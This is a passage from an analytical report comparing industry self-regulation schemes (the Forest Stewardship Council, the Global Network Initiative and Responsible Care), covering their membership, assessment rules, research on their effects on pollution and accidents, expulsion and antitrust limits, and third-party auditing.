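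The loss was large because Russia and Belarus together held more than a quarter of the world's certified area. About 46 million hectares of Russia's forest, or 5.7 per cent, were certified in 2019, and this later grew to almost 60 million. Belarus had at least 4 million more. FSC UK's *Facts and figures* (2025) gives a later world total of 162.6 million hectares, which is about 63 million below the mid-2021 figure.

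By the end of 2025 the certified area had recovered to 171.4 million hectares. FSC's *Reflections on 2025 and looking to the year ahead* presents this as growth in the organisation's impact, but the total was still below its level in about 2013. Political events explain most of that gap, because the certified area outside Russia and Belarus is probably somewhat larger than in 2021.

The tropics, where the campaign began, remain a small part of the FSC's certified area. WWF's Julia Young and IKEA's Mikhail Tarasov put the tropical share at 16 per cent in an article on the FSC's website, *History, partnership and calculated risk in times of change for the FSC* (2017). The FSC's figure for the end of 2025 was 13.5 million hectares, or 8 per cent. The two figures may define the tropics differently, so the share may not have halved.

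### The critics and the groups that left

The objections raised in Toronto persisted. Shortly before that meeting, the German campaign group Rettet den Regenwald had warned that the FSC might give the timber industry a "green veneer". Simon Counsell, who led the objectors in Toronto, co-edited a critical report on the FSC for the Rainforest Foundation in 2002. That November, the FSC's General Assembly adopted better procedures for suspending certificates and handling complaints.

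In 2008 the campaign groups FERN and Greenpeace issued a joint statement with the Swedish Society for Nature Conservation, calling for changes to restore the FSC's credibility. The timber company Precious Woods and an association of African timber firms also signed it, so the discontent extended to the timber industry. At that time three managers at ASI oversaw about 8,000 certificates. By 2011 the same number of managers oversaw more than 22,000.

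FERN gave up its FSC membership in June 2011. Greenpeace International did the same in 2018, saying that the FSC did not apply its standards consistently across regions. Some national Greenpeace offices remained members.

Some management scholars who studied the FSC's first two decades concluded that its model was in crisis. The FSC had brought opposing groups together to write new forestry standards, they accepted, but it had not transformed commercial logging or stopped tropical deforestation. They attributed these failures to the model rather than to poor administration. Companies, they argued, can pay for staff, travel and certificates year after year, while campaign groups have to choose between the FSC and their other work. They added that rival labels with easier rules limit how much the FSC can demand before companies leave.

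Campaign groups then have to choose between staying, which lends credibility to decisions they cannot control, and leaving, which loses them their vote. Each departure makes the label less credible and the remaining groups' position harder to defend. Equal votes in the chambers do not solve this, because a vote is little use to a group that cannot afford to take part.

A more recent critique concerns Chile, where the certified area expanded rapidly in 2013 and 2014. *The Role of Multistakeholder Initiatives in the Radicalization of Resistance* (Maher, Pedemonte-Rojas et al., 2024) links the FSC to hardening resistance among the Mapuche, an indigenous people in conflict with forestry companies. The critique is fundamental because schemes like the FSC exist partly to settle such disputes.

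The FSC and its supporters have responded to criticism. Young and Tarasov admit that deforestation continues and that small producers struggle to join. They think the FSC is most valuable for bringing opponents together, and credit the partnership between WWF and IKEA with helping to certify more than 35 million hectares. They also propose lighter audits for companies that can demonstrate good results. This would make joining cheaper but loosen the checks on those companies.

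Synnott disputes that the FSC should be judged by forest loss. He writes that individual founders may have hoped to end deforestation or to favour small community forests, but the aim they all accepted was to promote good forest management worldwide. By that standard, continuing forest loss does not prove that the FSC failed, since most clearing happens on land whose owners never applied for a certificate. This argument is less convincing for campaign groups, which joined because they expected the label to change what happened in the tropics.

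The predicted spiral of departures has not happened so far. Membership has more than doubled since 2002, and 132 new members joined in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. But a small company and an international campaign group each count as one member, so the total understates how much the loss of a group like Greenpeace matters to the label's credibility.

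## How the Global Network Initiative changed

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) grew out of a dispute over American internet companies in China. In 2004 the Chinese journalist Shi Tao used a Yahoo email account to send a foreign website the government's instructions to his newspaper about the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo gave Chinese investigators information about the account, and in 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

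Other companies soon faced similar criticism. Microsoft took down a Chinese journalist's blog, and in January 2006 Google opened a censored version of its search engine in China. The next month members of the US House of Representatives questioned executives from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and the equipment maker Cisco at a hearing. Congressman Chris Smith introduced a bill to restrict how American companies handled user data in countries that censored the internet, but Congress never passed it. At a second hearing, in November 2007, Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologised to the families of imprisoned users, and Yahoo settled their lawsuit a week later.

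GNI launched in October 2008 after two years of negotiations, according to a Global Network Initiative fact sheet, so the talks began around the time of the first hearing. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the only companies among its 22 founding members. The threat of a law was probably one of the companies' motives, but they also had reputations to repair.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), a guide for assessors, explains how a company should apply the principles when a government demands data or censorship. The company should check whether the government followed its own laws and procedures. It should read the demand narrowly, ask for more information, and refuse or go to court where it has grounds. If it cannot reduce the harm alone, it should seek help from others with expertise or influence.

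Suppose the police ask a messaging company for the records of all 5,000 members of a protest group. The company asks for the legal order, finds that it covers only three named suspects, and hands over only their records. It has followed the principles, although the suspects may still go to prison.

The principles might not have saved Shi Tao. The Chinese demand concerned a single account, so Yahoo could have done little to narrow it. A company can do more to protect users earlier, when it decides which services to offer in a country and where to store the data. Assessors therefore also examine how companies weigh human rights risks before making these decisions.

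### How an assessment works

Companies can spend a year as observers before becoming full members of the Global Network Initiative. Member companies pay a yearly fee that rises with their revenue, and observers pay 30 per cent of it. After a year of full membership, a company assesses itself using the assessors' standard questions and presents the result to the board. The board gives no verdict at this stage, but it can point out problems for the company to address before its first outside assessment.

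GNI's Accountability Committee accredits the assessors. Any GNI member can join the committee after completing training and promising confidentiality. Firms that want to be assessors pay a fee, submit the CVs of the people who will do the work and confirm that they meet GNI's criteria for independence and competence.

The company then picks any firm from the accredited pool and agrees the price and timetable with it directly. As in Responsible Care, the company is therefore the client of the firm that assesses it. If another member or GNI's staff doubt the assessor's independence, the board decides by simple majority.

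The first part of the assessment, the process review, covers the company's systems and procedures. Its questions include whether a senior manager directs the company's human rights work and, with a suggested limit of 50 words, how the board oversees that work. The answers describe the procedures in force at the end of the reporting period. Assessors consider earlier procedures only where they are relevant, for example to one of the cases.

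The second part, the case review, examines whether the company followed its procedures in practice. An assessment typically includes eight cases. GNI suggests four about government demands (two on freedom of expression and two on privacy) and at least two about how the company checks for human rights risks. The cases should include refusals and legal challenges as well as compliance. Equipment makers rarely receive government demands, so GNI encourages them to show how they vet customers before a sale.

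GNI's non-company members suggest cases for each company's assessment, and the company puts forward its own. The assessor proposes a selection from both lists, and the company and the assessor must agree on it. If they leave out a case that the non-company members suggested, the assessor must say so in the report and explain why. A company can therefore block an awkward case, but it can't hide from the reviewers that someone proposed it.

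Cases that are good for discussion make a poor sample because they are few and not chosen at random. If a company received 40,000 government demands in the reporting period, four cases would cover one in 10,000, unless a case dealt with a group of similar demands. The cases can show how the company handled some difficult decisions, but not how often it follows its own rules.

The company may write the first draft of most of the report, including the cases. The assessor then checks the draft by asking for evidence. The cases should be based on original documents and interviews with the people involved. Only the assessor may write certain parts, such as the comments on each case and the recommendations. The company gets two chances to correct errors and remove confidential material before the report goes to GNI.

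A task force drawn from the Accountability Committee receives the report three weeks before a meeting with the company and the assessor. At the meeting, the assessor must not reveal non-public information that the report leaves out. The task force then makes an initial finding and recommendations, and the board makes the final decision. Companies hold half the seats on the board, not counting the independent chair's, compared with a third of the votes in the FSC.

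The board's test of good faith and improvement depends heavily on where the company started. Suppose one company was telling 20 per cent of affected users about government demands at its last assessment and now tells 40 per cent, while another told 90 per cent both times. Only the first has improved, though the second company's users are much better informed. The board also allows for differences in size and business model, and GNI sets no minimum percentage.

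### What the assessors cannot see

The assessors' limited access was controversial from the start. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group and founding member of GNI, criticised the first outside assessments in 2012. The companies had picked their own assessors, and the full board saw only redacted reports. GNI called the exercise an initial set of assessments, not an audit. Its published conclusions were general, for example that the three companies had processes for reviewing government requests.

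EFF also pointed out that companies could withhold information to protect trade secrets or their lawyers' advice. GNI's board had acknowledged this problem but judged the assessments rigorous and credible. EFF still gave the companies credit for letting assessors examine their practices, and thought GNI could raise standards if outside campaigners kept up the pressure.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from the services of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and other companies. EFF resigned from GNI that October because, it said, American secrecy rules prevented the companies from speaking openly about their own privacy and security. It also doubted that even an independent assessor could uncover secret surveillance.

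This objection was harder to answer than the criticisms of 2012. GNI could have addressed those by choosing the assessors itself or showing the board unredacted reports, but it could not release companies from American law, which barred them from disclosing secret surveillance orders. An assessor could still check whether a company's lawyers reviewed such orders, but not how they had dealt with a particular one. Users could easily have assumed that a favourable assessment covered surveillance that no assessor had seen.

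In response, GNI kept the assessments and called for a change in the rules. It had already said publicly that companies should be allowed to reveal more about government orders, a position EFF acknowledged when it left. Human Rights Watch and the Committee to Protect Journalists remained members. In January 2014 the US Justice Department settled a lawsuit with several companies, including GNI's three founding companies, and let them publish the number of national security orders in broad ranges. The settlement helped the public judge the scale of the surveillance but did not let assessors examine individual orders.

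The same month, GNI's board found all three companies compliant with the principles, according to *Company Assessments*, GNI's list of its announcements. EFF had given up its say over cases and verdicts, much as the campaign group FERN had given up its vote in the FSC two years earlier.

The present rules still let companies control what assessors report. A company may withhold trade secrets and legal advice, as well as other information to honour its contracts or protect users' privacy. Assessors also need the company's permission to include non-public material in the report. They must report gaps in their access, which alerts the reviewers but doesn't help to fill the gaps.

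### Five cycles of assessments

GNI has greatly expanded the number of companies it assesses, and it has changed how it publishes the results.

| Cycle | Companies | What GNI published |
|---|---|---|
| First, completed in 2013/14 | Google, Microsoft and Yahoo | A summary of the early assessments in April 2012 and a report in January 2014 |
| Second, 2015/16 | The same three, Facebook and LinkedIn | A report in July 2016 |
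| Third, 2018/19 | Eleven | A report on all eleven |
| Fourth, 2021/22 | Eleven | A report in October 2023 and separate case studies in February 2024 |
| Fifth, since 2024 | Fifteen planned | Part of the annual report, with six companies in November 2026 and others due in 2027 |

GNI's growth from five companies to eleven came mostly from telecommunications. Seven telecoms companies that had run their own forum on human rights joined in 2017: Millicom, Nokia, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia and Vodafone, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*. This extended the principles to network operators, which governments can order to cut off service to a whole region.

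GNI could not easily handle so many assessments at once. Until the fourth cycle, the board reviewed every company at roughly the same time, as Aung explains in *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment* (2025). For the fifth cycle, GNI split the companies into groups, gave the first review to the new task forces, and moved the results into its annual reports.

Aung reported in January 2025 that assessors had examined three companies in late 2024 and that GNI would give its verdicts in early 2025. Assessors were due to examine six more companies in early 2025 and the rest by the end of that year. The timetable slipped, and only six companies, apparently including the first three, completed their assessments in 2025 (Anjum 2026, *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*). They were Google, Meta, Verizon, Zoom, the African mobile operator MTN and the Wikimedia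 Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Microsoft, Nokia, Ericsson and Cloudflare followed in 2026.

The new schedule also left gaps in the record. The previous reporting period ended in September 2021, but the fifth cycle's periods for returning companies began in April or October 2022. Assessors may take cases from the months in between only by exception. For both groups of companies, those months include the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when Russia blocked Facebook and put heavy pressure on foreign platforms.

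The public record is fuller than it was in 2012. GNI promises to publish the board's decision on each company, and Anjum reports recommendations that Zoom set up a human rights team under a senior manager, that MTN simplify its handbook for local staff who are not experts, and that the Wikimedia Foundation write down how it responds to governments in different countries.

The change is less clearly an improvement on the fourth cycle. Readers used to get one report on all the companies, but now they have to combine annual reports from different years. In the fourth cycle, the public waited about 25 months after the reporting period ended for the results. The wait has since fallen to 22 months or less for Google, Meta and Verizon, but it was 28 months for MTN, Zoom and the Wikimedia Foundation, which were new to assessment and whose reporting period ended in June 2024.

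Companies can still withhold from GNI's report any non-public information they gave the board. They must publish their own account of the outcome within six months, but they choose the format and show GNI the account first. Publication has become more regular and specific since 2012, but outsiders still have no way to check the verdicts.

Anjum describes the established members as increasingly mature, based mostly on how they organise their work. Google has linked its human rights council to a company-wide compliance council, and Meta has two senior executives overseeing the work and a route for taking problems to the chief executive. These procedural changes may lead to better decisions, but a company could make all of them and still hand over as much data as before.

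Some of these procedures also overlap with European law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to users' rights. Google built this duty into risk procedures that the GNI principles had already influenced, and the Wikimedia Foundation used its earlier human rights assessments for its first report under the Act. GNI's assessors may now take account of a company's compliance with such laws if it has been independently checked.

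Anjum sees this overlap as support for GNI's approach, because members were better prepared for the law. But the code also loses depth, in Downs and colleagues' sense, when the law would make a platform assess its risks anyway. Something similar happened to Responsible Care as chemical regulation caught up. GNI loses only some of its depth, because the European law does not cover how a company responds to police demands in Asia or Africa.

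### Do members behave better than other companies?

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme, scores large internet and telecoms companies on their published policies, including those on government demands, whether or not they belong to GNI. Higher scores for members would not by themselves show that GNI changed how companies handle those demands. GNI encourages its members to publish such policies, so a member could earn a higher score without handling any demand differently. Companies that already cared about users' rights may also have been more likely to join.

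Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025) notes that Yahoo had done comparatively well in earlier editions. Those scores could reflect GNI membership or what Yahoo learned from the Shi Tao case before GNI existed. The 2025 edition dropped Yahoo because, under private-equity ownership, it no longer met the selection criteria, so there are no new scores to compare with its earlier ones. The scores therefore can't show whether GNI changes its members' behaviour, and internet companies have no equivalent of the chemical industry's public emissions register.

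### Who belongs to GNI in 2026

GNI had 125 members at the end of 2025, as Anjum reported in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Nineteen had joined that year, seven of them based outside Europe and North America. Nearly all the new members announced on GNI's *Membership* page between October 2024 and November 2025 were campaign groups, academics or investors. GNI has therefore gained more people to review assessments, but few companies for them to review.

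Not every company has stayed under assessment. Evoca and Websense joined around 2011, but neither was among the five companies in the second cycle. The ten companies named so far for the fifth cycle include none of the six mobile operators that took part in 2018/19. Only five places remain, so at least one of the six has probably left GNI or dropped out of the assessments.

Yahoo is not among the ten either, although Google and Microsoft are. No Chinese or Russian company is on the list, so the code does not cover the platforms that operate under some of the strictest censorship.

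On 16 November 2026 AppLogic Networks became a full GNI member after a year as an observer (Legorreta, *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency*, 2026). The company, formerly called Sandvine, sells technology for inspecting and managing network traffic. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on a trade blacklist because Egypt's government had used its products for mass monitoring and censorship. The department removed it that October, after the company changed its business.

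Given its past, AppLogic could be a case of adverse selection, although GNI had a year to get to know the company before admitting it. Outsiders can't yet tell whether AppLogic joined to deflect criticism or to learn from rights groups, because it must spend another year as a member and assess itself before an independent assessor examines it.

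## Compulsory membership and the threat of expulsion

No internet company has to join GNI, and most have not. Most American chemical companies are also outside Responsible Care, though people often describe it as mandatory. "Mandatory" can refer to three arrangements with very different effects.

If an association makes its code a condition of membership, a company can still avoid the code by not joining. Compulsory membership removes that choice. Lawyers in many American states, for example, cannot practise without joining the state bar. An association can expel members that break its code even if membership is voluntary, but it may never do so, even if the code is binding.

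Responsible Care is a condition of membership. According to the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1990-1991 Directory*, the bylaws obliged members to accept the guiding principles, help to develop the codes and make "good-faith efforts" to carry them out. King and Lenox report that the association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently operated in a way inconsistent with the code. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association maintained that it had expelled nobody, although Nash reports that some companies were said to have resigned under pressure to do more.

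GNI also binds every company that joins to its principles, and its board judges whether each company is acting in good faith. A good-faith test makes expulsion hard to justify, because it is harder to show that a company isn't trying than that it missed a target.

The FSC has the loosest link between membership and rules, since a forest owner can hold a certificate without being a member. But its sanctions affect business more. A company that loses its certificate can no longer sell its timber as certified, whereas a chemical company that leaves its association can keep selling the same products unless its customers object.

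None of the three codes has compulsory membership. As Lenox (2003) points out in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, a company can therefore always escape punishment by leaving, which limits what an association can enforce. Suppose membership is worth $300,000 a year in lobbying, advice and reputation to a company that makes solvents. If the code costs $200,000 a year to follow and somebody checks, the threat of expulsion is enough to make the company comply. If the association tightens the code so that it costs $400,000, the company is better off resigning. The association would then lose the company's fees, so it has a reason not to make the code that strict.

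### Responsible Care's record without expulsions

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care in the years when members had to follow the code but the association expelled nobody. They matched the government's Toxic Release Inventory with business records on plant size, which gave them data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms.

They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the smallest accidental spill of each that must be reported under American law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each narrow sector and year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was positive if it released more than expected for its size and negative if it released less. Each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores,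 weighted by plant size.

In 1990, firms were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known or concentrated on chemicals. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Firms were also more likely to be members if they polluted more than others in their sector or were in a dirtier sector. King and Lenox found little sign that this pattern changed between 1991 and 1996, either through dirty firms rushing to join or through clean firms leaving to protect their reputations.

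King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have counted their releases more carefully than other firms, which could explain part of their higher reported emissions.

In their main models of how fast firms improved, members' scores improved more slowly than outsiders', by 0.045 points a year. This yearly gap was small relative to the scores' standard deviation of 0.8, but it was unlikely to be due to chance. Because these models compare members with outsiders, a lasting difference between the two groups can look like an effect of the code. If members tended to own older plants that were harder to clean up, for example, they would have improved more slowly with or without Responsible Care.

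To deal with this, King and Lenox added firm fixed effects, which give each firm its own baseline. The estimate then depends on how a firm's rate of improvement changed when it joined or left. In this version, the gap between members and outsiders was no longer statistically significant.

The estimate for firms grew from 0.045 to 0.070, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, almost tripled, so this does not mean that the gap had closed. A firm that was a member throughout 1990 to 1996 provides no direct evidence in such a model, because its membership never changed. Membership rose only from 130 to 160 firms, so the result depended on a small number of firms. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true effect could have been anything from a slowdown of about 0.15 points a year to a gain of about 0.01.

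The estimate for individual plants shrank from 0.021 to 0.009, so some of the original gap between plants may have come from lasting differences that the main model did not account for. The margin of error around the smaller estimate also includes a modest benefit. Together, these results are weak evidence that Responsible Care slowed its members down and no evidence that it sped them up.

King and Lenox also ran a test that was less affected by the small number of firms that changed status. They compared how fast each firm cut its total emissions before and after 1990. This comparison could use all existing members, because the code began to apply to them at the same time. From 1990, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. With firm fixed effects, the figures were about 12 and 1, and the difference remained statistically significant.

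King and Lenox suggest that the code may have done more for outsiders than for members, perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to the firms that had not joined. If so, the comparison understates the code's benefits in another way. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. A small problem is that King and Lenox date the start of the programme to October 1989, a year later than the association's directory does. If the directory is right, their "before" period includes a year of Responsible Care, though the association was still writing some of the codes in 1990.

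In the Duke Chronicle's 2002 report on the research, the industry's spokesman, Yosie, cited that year's reforms and the recognition that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had given Responsible Care, but the industry offered no emissions figures of its own. The reforms, which led to compulsory certification from 2005, were a reason to expect better results later, but they came too late to affect results in the 1990s.

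### More pollution, fewer accidents

Comparing members with outsiders is hard because firms choose whether to join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the result.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with the chemical company Dow. Suppose local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey. Following Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because Dow has to do some of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, the code also covers its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. Researchers can then use the Louisiana plant to help estimate the effect of membership.

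Suppose 100 plants have parent companies that face pressure at another site, and 100 similar plants have parents that do not. In the first group, 60 plants belong to Responsible Care members, compared with 20 in the second. If plants in the first group emit an average of 104 tonnes each and those in the second emit 100, the first group emits 400 tonnes more in total. Since the only relevant difference between the groups is the 40 extra memberships, each membership has added 10 tonnes.

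The method fails if pressure on a firm's New Jersey plant affects pollution at its Louisiana plant other than through membership in Responsible Care. For example, Dow's engineers might learn how to cut waste at one plant and use the technique at the other. This would make Responsible Care look more effective than it was, so it could not explain a finding that members polluted more. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used other instruments, including whether a firm had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

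The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the code appears to have set its members' plants back by roughly four years. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in a measure of air pollution, and only in some of its analyses. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that Responsible Care reduced pollution on average.

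The same researchers reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which used similar data on 2,963 plants. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act already required firms to control these, so a firm with a high share could join Responsible Care without spending much more on pollution control. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argued that the control equipment, which burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant, has little to do with preventing falls or explosions.

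By this method, membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. Propensity score matching pairs members' plants with outsiders' plants that were similarly likely to be in the code, judged by features such as size. It gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the actual accident rate at members' plants at 1.59 per 100 a year, so a reduction of 0.66 would be a cut of roughly 30 per cent.

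The larger estimate depends on how many accidents members would have had without the code, which nobody can observe. The slides give these predictions from the statistical model:

| Type of accident | Per 100 members' plants a year, without the code | With the code |
|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents, such as leaks and explosions, and accidents linked to breaches of the code's safety subjects | 6.70 | 0.95 |
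| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The predictions without the code cannot all be right, because they show process and code-related accidents happening more often than all serious accidents, of which they are a subset. The model also predicts that, without the code, members' plants would have had almost four times as many accidents as outsiders' plants, which had 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The reductions in all accidents and in process and code-related accidents were statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents was not significant. The 69.3 per cent figure is therefore probably too high.

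The matching estimate looks more plausible, but matching can only account for measured differences. The true benefit would be smaller than 0.66 if members already had more safety-minded managers before they joined, and larger if they handled more dangerous materials than the data show.

Responsible Care could still have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that a firm with fewer accidents saves on insurance and legal claims, and that better management attention can prevent many accidents at low cost. The yearly reports that chief executives signed and pressure from their peers may have drawn that attention to safety. Workers also have an interest in safer plants. But cutting toxic releases often requires new equipment, and a firm might gain nothing by buying it because the law left some of the chemicals unregulated.

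Evidence on transport supports the same conclusion. Nash describes research on 16 medium-sized companies, all of which had begun auditing the hauliers that carried their chemicals and demanded more from their distributors than they had before Responsible Care. The research included no companies outside Responsible Care for comparison, so it does not prove that the code caused the changes, but the companies were asking others to do much of the work.

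The results on accidents weaken the claim that a code needs expulsions to have any effect. The period studied ended in 2001, before certification became compulsory, and the association had no record of expelling members. Even without expulsions, Responsible Care may have changed conduct where the changes saved its members money. The evidence on pollution suggests that a code without sanctions was not enough where compliance was expensive and brought few private benefits.

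### Whether expulsions keep polluters out

Lenox and Nash tested the link between expulsion and adverse selection more directly. They compared four trade association codes across more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Lenox reports that dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the codes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The codes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling noncompliant members, and the less successful ones did not.

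Lenox presents expulsion as a speculative explanation. With only four codes to compare, any other difference between the associations could explain the pattern just as well. Some textile companies, for example, adopted their industry's code because they supplied clothing brands that had their own standards, and such companies may have been cleaner to begin with. Causation could also run the other way, since an association whose members are mostly clean can more easily expel the few that are not.

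The best-documented expulsions come from the National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and sell them on. Its code, the Responsible Distribution Process, began in 1991. Nash reports what happened as the association tightened its checks:

- In 1992 it suspended several companies that missed the deadline for their first self-assessment. All of them later complied and rejoined.
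- From October 1994 members had to post their environmental policies to an outside firm for review. Three companies refused, and the association ended their membership in 1995.
- After the 1998 vote for compulsory on-site audits, the association removed nine companies that refused them.

By April 2000 the auditors had made more than 120 visits and found three companies that needed a second. A company with a deficient management system had a year to correct it and paid for the new audit. All the expulsions that Nash describes were for refusing an inspection, not for failing one. The expelled companies may well have had more to hide, but nobody knows, because they left without an audit.

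The association also refused to name the companies it had removed. This limited the damage to their reputations, and customers who wanted to avoid them had to identify them on their own. But distributors had another reason to stay, because chemical manufacturers were already inspecting their sites and could stop supplying them.

Expulsions can also affect who applies. Lenox describes "loners", firms that control their pollution without joining the code, and suggests that membership could harm a clean firm's reputation if outsiders associate the code with polluters. Expelling the worst performers would make membership more attractive to such firms. However, King and Lenox found no sign of clean firms leaving Responsible Care in the 1990s.

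### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power is the strongest example of an industry policing itself. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator joined, although no law required it. INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff from other operators, who know how a plant should run and can recognise shortcuts.

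The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses the plants, stands behind INPO. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice chosen to show the Commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on INPO, called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that resigned from INPO would still need the Commission's permission to run its reactors, so leaving would not protect it from the Commission.

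Chemical companies had no comparable fear. A company that resigned from the industry association still had to obey pollution law, but the law did not cover everything in the code. The association could pass a member's poor record to a regulator only if the regulator had power over the conduct involved.

Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox point to conditions that other industries may lack. There were few nuclear operators, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. The companies also had a shared reputation to protect.

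INPO's near-universal membership rules out adverse selection but makes its effect hard to measure. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that when nearly every firm in an industry adopts a code at the same time, researchers have no similar outsiders to compare them with. The Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO.

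### How antitrust law limits punishment

Antitrust law protects competition, so officials are suspicious when rivals agree to punish a competitor. For example, the largest solvent makers might refuse to sell ingredients to a small company until it joins their safety code. The small company may be dangerous, or it may just charge less. The large companies would gain from the refusal either way, so citing safety doesn't prove that safety is their motive.

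According to Lenox, fines by an association are likely to raise antitrust concerns, and firms may not jointly boycott a competitor or raise its costs. This leaves expulsion as the main formal penalty. Andrew King warns, in a piece published by the Tuck School of Business, that even an association's sanctions against its own members may break the law. An association of AI developers would face the same problem in the United States.

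Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, took a more permissive view in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust*. He wrote that the authorities would not accept as legitimate self-regulation efforts to exclude innovative rivals, but he warned against letting rigid or outdated readings of the law block well-intended codes. He recommended clear and fair procedures to prevent abuse. According to an FTC text on trade associations, enforcers became more receptive to such codes partly because they knew they lacked the staff and expertise to fine-tune every market.

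The law may therefore allow more than cautious associations attempt. But the threat of expulsion is strongest when a company cannot do business without being a member, and that is also when expelling it looks most like shutting out a competitor. If companies do not need to be members, an association can expel them freely, but doing so has little effect.

Governments could relax the limits. Lenox mentions a proposal to let chemical companies that follow a code charge higher prices to those that do not. Chemical companies buy so much from each other that the higher prices could be a powerful penalty. The proposal would also give the large companies a legal way to raise their rivals' costs, and Lenox warns that governments would have to weigh cleaner production against the risk of collusion.

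King and Lenox prefer to leave punishment to "informed outsiders", who have less to gain from a firm's failure than its rivals do. These could be regulators, independent certifiers, journalists or campaign groups. The FSC already does this partly through its independent certifiers. Outsiders must also be able to find out what each firm does. King and Lenox could use the emissions register, but they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

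## Checking by outside auditors

Where there is no public register, outsiders who want to know how a company behaves depend mostly on its auditors. All three codes use outside reviewers, but the phrase "third-party verification" covers very different arrangements. They differ in who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor examines, what the public can read, and what happens to a company that fails.

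| | Responsible Care (United States, since 2005) | FSC | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company, from approved firms | The forest owner, from accredited certifiers | The company, from accredited assessors |
| Who pays? | The company | The forest owner | The company |
| What does the auditor examine? | Management procedures at headquarters and a sample of plants | Procedures and practices in the forest, against more than 150 indicators | Procedures and about eight cases |
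| What can the public read? | Whether the company has a certificate | The failures the auditor found and how the company must correct them | The board's decision and some recommendations |
| What follows a failure? | The company must correct it to get its certificate, and missing the audit deadline starts the Council's governance process | A minor failure must be corrected within a year, a major one blocks a new certificate, and five can end an existing one | Recommendations, and a board verdict on whether the company is making good-faith efforts |

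The codes differ most in what auditors look at. One FSC indicator in the Congo Basin requires companies to have and follow guidelines for protecting soil and water, so the auditor has to read the guidelines and inspect the streams. A Responsible Care auditor checks that the company sets and reviews goals, whatever they are.

The FSC also publishes the most, but only about failures. The full audit report goes to the company, and Perspective pointed out that the public part never explains why an auditor judged that an indicator had been met. A lenient audit and a well-run forest can therefore produce the same public report. Audits are also expensive, which limits the time auditors can spend. A team with five eight-hour days for 150 indicators has 16 minutes for each, including time spent walking through the forest.

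### When a company hires its own auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it next year has a reason to be lenient. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note the same conflict of interest in company accounts, credit ratings, timber certification and environmental standards. In every market they knew of, the audited company hires the auditor directly. Reform is rare even after scandals. When Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

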